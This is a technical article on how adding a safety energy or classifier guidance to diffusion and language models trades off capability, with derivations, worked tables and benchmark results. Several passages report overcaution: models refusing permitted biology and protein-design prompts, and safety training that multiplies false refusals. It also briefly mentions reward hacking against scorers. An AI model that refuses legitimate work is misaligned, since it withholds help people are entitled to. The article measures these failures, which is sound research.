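# What happens to capability when a safety energy is composed with a generative model

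## What does it mean to add a safety energy to a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces new outputs, such as images, sentences or robot trajectories, by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from data. Developers who want fewer unsafe outputs can retrain the model, or they can leave it unchanged and attach a scorer. The scorer gives every output a number, called the safety energy, which is low if the output looks safe and high if it looks unsafe. The higher an output's energy, the more the combined system scales down its probability. This makes unsafe outputs rarer, but it also changes, to some degree, everything else the generator can do.

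### From energies to probabilities

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics, where a system is most often found in its low-energy states. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use it to describe most of modern machine learning in one notation. An energy function E assigns a number to every possible output x, and the probability of x is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

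where Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible outputs (an integral, if x is continuous). Lowering an output's energy by 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7. Z, the normalising constant or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same constant to every energy therefore changes nothing, since Z absorbs it.

Z is hard to compute because it is a sum with one term for every possible output. A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms. When E is a neural network, the sum usually can't be simplified algebraically. A random sample of texts would also give a poor estimate, because almost all of them would be gibberish that adds almost nothing to the sum.

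Most samplers in this field work from one of two quantities that do not contain Z. The first is the ratio of two probabilities, p(a)/p(b) = exp(E(b) − E(a)), where Z cancels. The second is the score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, which equals −∇E(x) because Z does not depend on x.

### Multiplying distributions

If two models have energies E₁ and E₂, multiplying their densities adds their energies, so the product is proportional to exp(−(E₁(x) + E₂(x))). The standard reference for building models this way is Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020), a thesis on models of the visual cortex, dates his proposal earlier, to 1999, and describes the energy-based framework as a generalisation of it.

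Hinton contrasted the product of distributions with the more familiar mixture, which is a weighted average of them. A product can be sharper than any of its components, which a mixture cannot, because each expert in a product can enforce a single requirement and leave the rest loosely constrained. In his example for sentences, one expert enforces agreement in tense and another enforces agreement in number. The product is the distribution that would result if every expert generated an output independently and they all started again until their outputs matched. This procedure is far too slow to be practical, and Hinton said from the start that products are hard to sample from. He also noted that a factor must be positive but need not be a probability distribution, and a safety factor generally isn't one.

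Take the trained generator p(x), the base model, as one factor and exp(−λE(x)) as the other, where E is now the safety energy. The result is the composed distribution:

q(x) = p(x)·exp(−λE(x)) / Z

The strength λ sets how much the safety energy counts, and λ = 0 gives the unchanged base model. Someone has to choose λ because, as Dai and Du point out, separately trained energies have no common scale. A safety scorer and a generator are usually trained separately, unlike Hinton's experts, which were trained together and could adjust to one another.

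Under this formula, any output that has zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after composition, so composition can only reweight outputs the base model can already produce. Two outputs with the same safety energy also keep their relative odds, however large λ is.

### Three kinds of safety energy

**A hard rule** sets E to zero inside the safe set and to infinity outside it. The composed distribution is then exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the sample being in the safe set, and λ has no effect. The clearest cases are in robotics. In *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm pack objects into a box without collisions. They trained a generative model for each type of constraint, with a roughly uniform distribution over the placements that satisfy it. For each task, they added up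 the energies of the constraints involved. The test for a constraint could be a hand-written rule, a learned classifier or the outcome of a physics simulation.

A classifier estimates c(x), the probability that x is safe, and the energy is E(x) = −log c(x). The safety factor is then c(x)^λ. At λ = 1, the composed distribution equals p(x | safe) by Bayes' rule, where the classifier's labels define "safe". Larger values of λ favor outputs with high c(x) more strongly.

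**A reward model** is a network that gives an output a grade r(x), often after training on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Here E(x) = −r(x), and the factor is exp(λr(x)). The resulting distribution is also the optimum of a common fine-tuning method for language models, which raises the reward but penalises departure from the base model. (Dai and Du write the energy in that case as −r/λ, so their λ is the reciprocal of the one here.) A reward has no natural point at which an output is safe enough, so harmless outputs still receive different grades.

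To illustrate the difference, suppose a model has only three possible answers. The classifier puts their probabilities of being safe at 0.99, 0.70 and 0.05, and the reward model grades them 2, 1 and −3.

| Answer | Base model | Hard rule | Classifier, λ = 1 | Classifier, λ = 4 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, everyday subject | 60% | 66.7% | 73.4% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Harmless, delicate subject | 30% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
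| Dangerous | 10% | 0% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |

The hard rule leaves the two harmless answers at their original odds of two to one. The classifier at λ = 4 nearly eliminates the dangerous answer, but also cuts the harmless answer on a delicate subject to about a third of its former share.

### Two kinds of generator

How a safety energy enters the process depends on how the generator builds its outputs.

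Diffusion models start from noise. During training, the developer takes a clean example x₀ and corrupts it to

x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (almost pure noise), with α_t shrinking and σ_t growing along the way. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. That prediction, divided by −σ_t, is an estimate of the score of the noisy data, so the network has in effect learned the gradient of an energy at every noise level. A little algebra also turns the score into a denoised estimate, the expected clean output given the noisy one:

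x̂₀ = (x_t + σ_t²·∇log p_t(x_t)) / α_t

This estimate is an average over all the clean outputs that x_t could have come from. Early in the process it is blurry, so any scorer trained on finished images may score it inaccurately.

The sampler starts with random noise and removes a little at each step. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives hundreds of steps as common practice, though faster methods exist. Flow models use the same blend of data and noise but learn a velocity, the direction in which x_t should move, and follow it from noise to data. The velocity, the noise prediction and the denoised estimate are interchangeable once t is known, so most of what holds for steering diffusion models also holds for flow models. In both, a safety gradient can be added at every step.

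Language models of the usual, autoregressive kind emit one token at a time. They write the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁)·p(x₂ | x₁)·p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)·…

An autoregressive model normalises each factor only over the vocabulary, so it avoids the intractable Z and can draw an exact sample in a single pass from left to right. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), the central trade-off is that autoregressive models need a fixed structure to give exact probabilities, while energy-based models are free in form but have no tractable normalising constant.

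Multiplying a language model's distribution by exp(−λE), where E is the safety energy and λ its weight, reintroduces a normalizing constant. The energy scores whole texts, but the model generates each token before the rest of the text exists. The correct next-token probability under the composed distribution therefore depends on the average of exp(−λE) over every possible continuation. Practical methods estimate this average, often with a learned value function.

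### Guidance

Guidance is the usual way to steer a diffusion model. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a classifier to the score at each step:

guided score = ∇log p_t(x_t) + λ·∇log c_t(x_t)

Here c_t(x_t) is the probability of the desired label given the noisy output. With E = −log c, the second term is −λ∇E, which points downhill on the safety energy. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They used class labels such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi" rather than safety labels, but the arithmetic is the same. They trained the classifier on noised images so that it could take x_t as input, and at each step they shifted the mean of the next sample along the classifier's gradient.

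Classifier-free guidance does without the separate classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with class labels and, by dropping the label at random, without them. At sampling time they combined its two noise predictions:

guided noise = (1 + w)·ε(x_t, label) − w·ε(x_t)

The difference between the two predictions acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier. The formula corresponds to the distribution p(x)·p(label | x)^(1+w), so λ = 1 + w when the base model is the unlabelled one. Each step requires two evaluations of the network.

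Classifier-free guidance was partly motivated by a suspicion that samples guided by a classifier might score well only because they fool classifiers. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which an input is deliberately built to fool a classifier, and the standard image metrics also rely on a classifier. Classifier-free guidance produced similar gains without any classifier gradient, which weakens the suspicion for image classes but does not settle the question for safety scorers.

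Both formulas add scores at each noise level. Adding noise does not commute with multiplying distributions, so a guided sampler only approximates the composed distribution.

### What counts as capability

Capability here means the quality of individual outputs, the variety of the whole set, and success on legitimate tasks. Task success is the most direct to check, by testing whether the planner still reaches the goal and whether the language model still answers the chemistry student's question. Measuring quality and variety requires statistics, and the common ones are easy to misread.

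The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones. An evaluator passes both sets through Inception, an image classifier, takes 2,048 internal features per image, and fits a Gaussian to each set. With means μ and ν and covariance matrices A and B,

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2·Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. FID mixes quality and variety in one number, and the experiments on guidance show what that can hide. Dhariwal and Nichol also reported precision, the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The results below are for a model already trained with class labels, at a resolution of 256×256.

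| Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At guidance scale 10, FID is still better than with no guidance, but recall has fallen by half, a loss that a reader who saw only the FID would miss. FID does eventually worsen as guidance gets stronger. For a 64×64 model, Ho and Salimans found that it improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at w = 0.1 and then worsened to 26.22 at w = 4.

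FID is also biased when the sample is small. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few thousand images are too few to estimate them well. The estimation error shows up as distance between the two sets, and it doesn't average out because FID cannot go below zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for which the true distance should be about zero. With 10,000 images, the FID was still about 8.1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian data the worst-case bias is on the order of d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of samples.

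Using the same number of samples for every model does not fully correct for bias in FID, because the bias also depends on the model. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that one model can therefore beat another just by having a smaller bias. *Demystifying MMD GANs* constructs a case in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranks two models in the wrong order. If a safety filter discards nine outputs in ten and the evaluator computes FID on the rest, the smaller sample alone will make the filtered model look worse. If the reference set contains the kind of image that the safety term is meant to remove, successful removal will also worsen the FID.

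The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, uses the same features but fits no Gaussian. It measures the similarity of pairs of images with the function (xᵀy/d + 1)³, then adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It has an unbiased estimator. On medical images, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) found that cutting the sample from 600 images to 50 inflated a version of FID by a median of 29%, while KID on the same images stayed flat. An unbiased estimator can still vary from sample to sample. In tests on radiology images, *M3-Score* (2026) found that its own kernel-based measure varied by 6.7% between repeated draws of 100 images, against 3.6% for FID. *MIND* (Sander, 2026) proposes a replacement for FID that needs 5,000 samples instead of 50,000.

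The Vendi score measures only variety and needs no reference set. The evaluator builds a table of similarities between all n outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, divides the table by n, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is an effective number of different outputs, from 1 if all are the same to n if no two have anything in common. Random noise can score very high, so the Vendi score is of little use without a measure of quality.

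For text, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on held-out human text measures how well a model predicts language. Computing this for a composed distribution requires Z, so evaluators often measure how probable the steered text is under another language model instead. Fluent text scores well on this version, but so does bland text, and a generator that repeats one safe sentence can have a very low perplexity.

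### Where the losses come from

When a steered generator does worse than its base model, the loss can have three sources.

A loss of capability may come from the target distribution itself. The composed distribution differs from the base model's, so even a perfect sampler would reproduce the difference, as with the harmless answer on a delicate subject in the invented example above.

The sampler may miss the target. In *Compositional Diffusion Models for Powered Descent Trajectory Generation with Flexible Constraints*, Briden, Zucchelli and colleagues (2024) combined separately learned constraints to plan spacecraft landings. This was less accurate than training on every combination of constraints, and they attribute most of the difference to the sampling method. They still kept the fast, inexact sampler because an optimiser refines its trajectories afterwards.

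The safety scorer may be inaccurate. Its errors can suppress harmless outputs, and they can also let a sampler, or a generator trained against the scorer, get good safety scores without producing safer outputs.

A single measurement rarely shows whether a failure comes from the classifier or the sampler. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model at scale 1, their classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% of belonging to the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At scale 10 they did. The failure at scale 1 could have come from the classifier's errors, the sampler's approximation, or both, and the experiment does not separate the two.

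## How much capability is lost even if sampling is perfect?

Even with perfect sampling, the composed distribution differs from the base model's. The capability lost to this difference depends only on the base model, the safety energy and λ, so one can calculate it by hand in small cases.

### The smallest change for a given gain in safety

The usual measure of how far a distribution q has moved from the base model p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

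KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x))

The KL divergence from the old distribution p to the new distribution q is the average log ratio of new to old probability, over outputs drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if q can produce an output that p cannot. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

A developer wants outputs with low energy and also wants to stay close to the base model. Write ⟨E⟩_q for the mean energy under q. The developer's problem is then to find the distribution that minimises

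⟨E⟩_q + KL(q‖p)/λ

where a larger λ makes departures from the base model cheaper. Call the composed distribution q_λ. Taking the logarithm of its formula, p(x)·exp(−λE(x))/Z, and averaging over q gives

KL(q‖q_λ) = KL(q‖p) + λ⟨E⟩_q + log Z

and therefore

⟨E⟩_q + KL(q‖p)/λ = (KL(q‖q_λ) − log Z)/λ

Only KL(q‖q_λ) on the right-hand side depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_λ, so the composed distribution is the unique solution. So no distribution with the same or a smaller KL from the original model has a lower mean energy, because its sum would then be smaller than the minimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for rewards.

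This argument does not account for capability. A shift away from gibberish and a shift away from correct answers give the same KL if the probabilities are the same. KL does limit the damage, because by Pinsker's inequality a capability scored from 0 to 1 cannot change by more than √(KL/2). But at 0.05 nats that limit is already 16 percentage points, so a small KL is only weak evidence that capability is preserved.

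### Removing only the unsafe outputs

Let S be the set of safe outputs and P(S) the probability that the base model produces one. The exact conditional distribution, which a hard rule produces, multiplies the probability of every safe output by 1/P(S), so their relative odds stay as they were. The log ratio is also the same for every output, so the divergence is simply

KL = −log P(S)

No distribution that avoids all unsafe outputs can have a smaller one. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove the equivalent result for choosing a single token, as part of a method for limiting false interventions.

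The effect on capability has an equally simple form. Let c(x) be the capability shown in output x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact conditioning changes its mean by

(1 − P(S)) × (mean c of safe outputs − mean c of unsafe outputs)

The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed the probability of an unsafe output. If 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, removing exactly those outputs lowers any such measure by at most one percentage point. If the unsafe outputs are also the worse ones, as when a robot that collides also fails its delivery, removing them increases capability.

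### When a graded energy costs capability

Most scorers give graded energies, so the composed distribution also shifts the odds among safe outputs. The mean capability at strength λ is

⟨c⟩_λ = Σ c(x)·p(x)·exp(−λE(x)) / Σ p(x)·exp(−λE(x))

Differentiating an exponential with respect to λ brings down a factor of −E(x). By the quotient rule, with all means taken under the composed distribution at the current λ,

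d⟨c⟩/dλ = −⟨cE⟩ + ⟨c⟩⟨E⟩ = −Cov(c, E)

Capability falls as λ increases if more capable outputs tend to have higher energy, and rises if they tend to have lower energy. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the identity for rewards, without the minus sign. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has a version for the total change in capability from 0 to λ, which equals the covariance, under the base model, between c(x) and q_λ(x)/p(x), the factor by which composition rescales each output's probability.

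If outputs at every energy level are equally capable on average, no value of λ changes mean capability. Substituting E for c shows that mean energy falls as λ increases, at a rate equal to the variance of E, so the safety score keeps improving until all remaining outputs have the same energy. Because this improvement is guaranteed, it doesn't show what happened to capability or any other property.

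The identity applies directly only to averages over single outputs. Variety is not such an average, but the share of each kind of output is, with c set to 1 for that kind and 0 for the rest. A kind of output loses share whenever its mean energy is above the current overall mean. If an image generator's scorer gives hospital scenes slightly higher energy than landscapes on average, the generator will produce fewer hospital scenes, even if all of them are harmless.

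For a language model, the relevant distribution is over answers to one prompt. Adding 2 to the energy of every answer to a toxicology question therefore changes nothing, because normalizing by Z cancels the shift. The capability loss comes from energy differences between answers to the same prompt, for instance if a correct explanation has a higher energy than "I can't help with that".

Because the covariance is taken under the current distribution, its sign can change as λ grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write that as optimisation gets stronger, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) proves, for a broader family of ways to reweight tokens, that if score and quality have a positive covariance,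 quality improves when the strength is small enough.

The curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of quality. For example, rewards might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with answers good only if their reward is between 0.6 and 0.7 or above 0.99. The share of good answers is then 11% at λ = 0, 14% at λ = 3, 13% at λ = 8 and 18% at λ = 20. A developer who sees capability begin to fall therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling, or that a peak is the only one.

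### A worked example

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question. Three of them do what the user asked and count as capable, but one of those three is harmful. The fourth evades the question. The last column shows the exact conditional distribution, with only the harmful answer removed.

| | Energy | Base model | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Harmful answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | 0 | 60% | 70.1% | 74.3% | 63.2% |
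| Correct answer that sounds sensitive | 1 | 15% | 6.4% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful answer | 4 | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| Evasive non-answer | 0 | 20% | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.1% |
| **Capability** | | 0.800 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.789 |
| **KL (nats)** | | 0 | 0.087 | 0.186 | 0.051 |

At λ = 0 the covariance between capability and energy is 0.07, of which the harmful answer contributes 0.04 and the sensitive-sounding one 0.03. By λ = 3 capability has dropped by 0.048, and removing the harmful answer accounts for 0.011 of that. The remaining 0.037 comes from assigning energy to the sensitive-sounding answer, which is legitimate. A scorer that gave that answer zero energy would avoid this loss.

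Some users lose more than the average suggests. Capability falls by about five points, but the sensitive-sounding answer goes from 15% to under 1%, so anyone who needs that answer loses nearly all access to it. This loss would hardly show up in an evaluation that only checked whether the model gave some correct answer.

At λ = 1, the composed distribution has a mean energy of 0.069, compared with 0.158 for the distribution with only the harmful answer removed. The composed distribution is therefore safer by the scorer's measure, although it still gives the harmful answer about once in a thousand times and the other never does. It is optimal for the energy it was given, but under that energy four sensitive-sounding answers are as bad as one harmful answer.

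The result also depends on what counts as capability. If the harmful answer counts as a failure, capability starts at 0.75, rises to 0.770 near λ = 0.5, and falls to 0.752 by λ = 3. At small λ, composition mostly removes the harmful answer. Once that answer is nearly gone, further increases in λ mostly remove the sensitive-sounding answer.

### Knowledge with harmful and legitimate uses

A better scorer could repair the loss in the example, but not if the useful answer and the harmful answer were the same text. For example, a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could both use the same protocol for growing a virus. The safety energy depends on the text, and at most also on the prompt, but not on who is reading. In such cases capability and energy are correlated even if the scorer is accurate, and any term that suppresses the protocol withholds it from both readers.

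Recent biology benchmarks give some idea of where such losses occur, although they do not measure composition. They test deployed models that developers have trained to refuse or placed behind filters. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts, running each prompt ten times per model. For general users, models should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most high-risk prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The permitted prompts it refused were concentrated in themes the benchmark places close to the boundary, such as basic questions about virology or biosafety.

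Of the 398 prompts that models are supposed to refuse, 149 concern research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. Refusing one of these prompts when a verified scientist sends it is a loss of capability, but the benchmark counts it as a success.

The trade-off is not fixed, however. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to permitted prompts changed by no more than about two points. By July, almost all its refusals came from the interface that serves the model, which suggests that Google added a filter outside the generator. This is the closest case here to attaching a hard rule to an unchanged model, although such a filter returns a refusal instead of sampling a new answer from the safe ones.

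*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of subject matter more tightly. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ mainly in the target: a human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Because every model received the same prompts, this spread reflects developers' choices about what to refuse, not the knowledge requested.

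Models that refused more also weren't always better at distinguishing dangerous targets from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtract each model's refusal rate on the human proteins from its rate on the most dangerous targets. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% smaller than its predecessors', and it detected the dangerous targets no better, so its additional refusals fell on harmless work, like the sensitive-sounding answer in the worked example.

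Some dual-use requests also have answers that are both safe and helpful. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) graded 20 models for safety and helpfulness on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. When a model answered both the benign and ambiguous versions safely, its answer to the ambiguous one was only 0.04 less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure covers only cases where the model found a safe answer, so it probably understates the loss for ambiguous requests in general.

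Composition does not favor helpful answers over others with equal energy, so how often it produces them depends on how often the base model does. Training can favor them directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the training reward, so that a safe but useless answer scores low. In a comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with this reward was safer on ambiguous requests than an otherwise identical model trained to refuse, and also more helpful. Part of that gain comes from rewarding helpfulness, which a safety energy alone does not do.

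### Safe outputs that the base model rarely produces

Exact conditioning on safety moves the output distribution further from the base model as safe outputs become rarer. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.05 nats if the base model is safe 95% of the time, 4.6 nats if it is safe 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it is safe one time in a million. If the base model never produces a safe output, the conditional distribution does not exist.

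A safety rate averaged over prompts can hide how much conditioning on safety changes a language model. Suppose a model is always safe on 95% of prompts and safe one time in a thousand on the rest. Its overall safety rate is still 95%, but conditioning on safety for each prompt gives a mean KL divergence from the original model of about 0.35 nats, nearly seven times what the overall rate implies.

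On the difficult prompts, the quality of the result depends almost entirely on the few safe outputs the base model produces. Suppose the model answers a request for a weapon recipe with the recipe 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is incoherent text and clear refusals in a ratio of two to one. Exact conditioning preserves that ratio, so the combined system's outputs are all safe, but two thirds of them are incoherent.

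A graded energy can instead leave a harmful output likely. If the recipe has an energy of 4 and the other outputs 0, then at λ = 1 the system still gives the recipe 95% of the time. Raising λ to 3 lowers this to 0.6%. But if the developer uses one λ for all prompts, that setting also nearly eliminates the sensitive-sounding answer in the worked example.

### What measurements of safety training show

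Researchers have measured the capability lost to safety training much more often than the capability lost to composition. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of an "alignment tax" to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites early evidence that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

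The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax*, a study by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned one, s1.1-32B, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions. In one dataset, each question came with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning was long and varied. They then tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

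Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time. After SafeChain, those figures fell to 56.3% and 30.8%. After the short refusals, they were 32.5% and 0.8%, which left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary language model it was made from. The trade-off between reasoning and safety varied a good deal between models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the science score of a third model, LIMO, by eight points without reducing its harmful answers.

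Composition would cause very little of this loss. A mathematics problem has no harmful answers, so a reasonable scorer would give every solution about the same energy, and the composed distribution would be almost the same as the base model's. Fine-tuning can reduce mathematical ability because it changes weights that the model also uses for mathematics. Training on short, fixed reasoning probably also taught the model to reason less on every task.

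*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this interference mathematically. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance over safety training, or zero if there is no drop. To a first approximation, the tax from one training step is −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the step size and the bracket is the inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients. This resembles the covariance identity, but the product runs over the network's weights rather than its outputs, so two tasks can conflict even if they share no outputs. The paper's method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient and trains on reasoning problems at the same time.

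A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.35 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before safety training and 73.84 after it. Four other ways of training for safety with reinforcement learning gave averages between 64.36 and 72.58. One extra correct answer on the 30-question mathematics contest, which was one of the five tests, would raise the average by more than the 0.49 gain, so the sound conclusion is that there was no measurable loss of capability. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

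Safety training can raise false refusals much more than it lowers test scores, and false refusals are more directly relevant to composition. Sun and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The rate rose from 4.67% to 47.67% after their safety training, while the model's average over the same five tests of capability fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered the false refusal rate to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original. A safety energy can cause this kind of loss even with perfect sampling if its scorer rates a refusal as safer than a correct answer to the same harmless prompt.

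## Does a guided diffusion sampler draw from the composed distribution?

The losses calculated so far are for a sampler that draws exactly from the composed distribution, which guided diffusion samplers only approximate. In the cases with an exact solution, the approximate guidance is mostly too strong, so the samples are less varied and have lower energy than exact samples from the composed distribution.

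### The correct guidance term

A diffusion sampler works backwards from noise, so it needs the score of a noisy version of whatever distribution it should produce. For the composed distribution q, that version comes from drawing a clean output x₀ from q and corrupting it in the usual way. If p(x_t | x₀) describes the corruption, the noisy density is

q_t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x_t | x₀)·p(x₀)·exp(−λE(x₀)) dx₀

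By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x₀)·p(x₀) equals p_t(x_t)·p(x₀ | x_t), where p(x₀ | x_t) is the distribution of clean outputs that x_t could have come from. The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x₀, so it comes out of the integral:

q_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t)·h_t(x_t) / Z, with h_t(x_t) = 𝔼[exp(−λE(x₀)) | x_t]

Here 𝔼 is the average over p(x₀ | x_t). Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

correct guided score = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log h_t(x_t)

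Probability theorists call h_t the Doob h-function. It is a kind of value function, since it averages exp(−λE) over all the ways the base model could complete the unfinished output. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lu, Chen and colleagues derived the formula in this energy notation and showed that earlier energy-guidance methods did not follow it.

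Computing the average directly would take many completions at every step, so Lu and colleagues trained a network to predict it. They add noise to a batch of clean examples and train the network to predict, from the noisy versions alone, how exp(−λE) is divided among the clean ones. With unlimited data and network capacity, the network's gradient is exact. The method did about as well as ordinary classifier guidance on ImageNet classes, and better than earlier methods on most tasks in a benchmark for learning control from recorded data. Because λ is inside the average, a network trained for one strength is not exact for another.

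A one-dimensional example makes the correct term concrete. Let the base model be N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the energy be (x − a)², so that outputs near a are safest. At λ = 1 the composed distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/3, and its mean lies two thirds of the way from 0 to a. Partway through sampling, the possible clean outputs form a bell curve around the denoised estimate x̂₀, with a variance v that falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the end. Working out the average gives

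∇log h_t = −λ∇(x̂₀ − a)² / (1 + 2λv)

The numerator is the energy gradient at the denoised estimate. The denominator reduces it while the output is still uncertain, because some of the possible completions already lie near a and the composed distribution gives those more weight. At λ = 1, the fraction equals a third of the gradient when sampling starts and reaches the full gradient only when no noise is left.

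### Adding scores at each noise level

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding the scores of two diffusion models at every noise level fails to sample from their product. The correct procedure multiplies the two clean densities and then adds noise. Adding the scores instead noises each density separately and then multiplies them, which generally gives the same result only when no noise is left. In two-dimensional tests, ordinary reverse diffusion with summed scores missed the product distribution, while a slower sampler using the same models came close. Du and colleagues concluded that the sampler, rather than the models, caused the failure.

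With a safety classifier, the error depends on λ. Suppose the classifier was trained on noisy outputs and is perfect, so that c_t(x_t) is the average of c(x₀) over the possible completions. At λ = 1 that average equals h_t, so classifier guidance is correct. At any other strength, the correct term is ∇log 𝔼[c(x₀)^λ | x_t], but guidance uses λ·∇log 𝔼[c(x₀) | x_t]. In the bell-curve example, with c(x) = exp(−(x − a)²), the guidance term is too large by a factor of (1 + 2λv)/(1 + 2v). At λ = 5, it is 3.7 times too large at the start of sampling.

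Classifier-free guidance makes the same error. If both of its noise predictions are exact, their difference is proportional to ∇log c_t, so the sampler follows the same path as one with a perfect noise-trained classifier. Theorems about ideal classifier-free guidance therefore also hold for an ideal safety classifier. Experiments on trained image models apply to safety classifiers only by analogy, because they use class labels or text prompts, and because a trained classifier's errors differ from those in a pair of noise predictions.

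Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a case in which everything is a bell curve. The unlabelled distribution has variance 2 and the labelled one has variance 1, with the same mean. They compared two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which is deterministic once it has its starting noise. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. With it, their formulas give these variances:

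| λ | Composed distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

For large λ, DDPM samples have about half the correct variance, while the variance of DDIM samples halves with every unit increase in λ. The choice of sampler can therefore determine how varied the guided samples are, even if it makes no difference without guidance.

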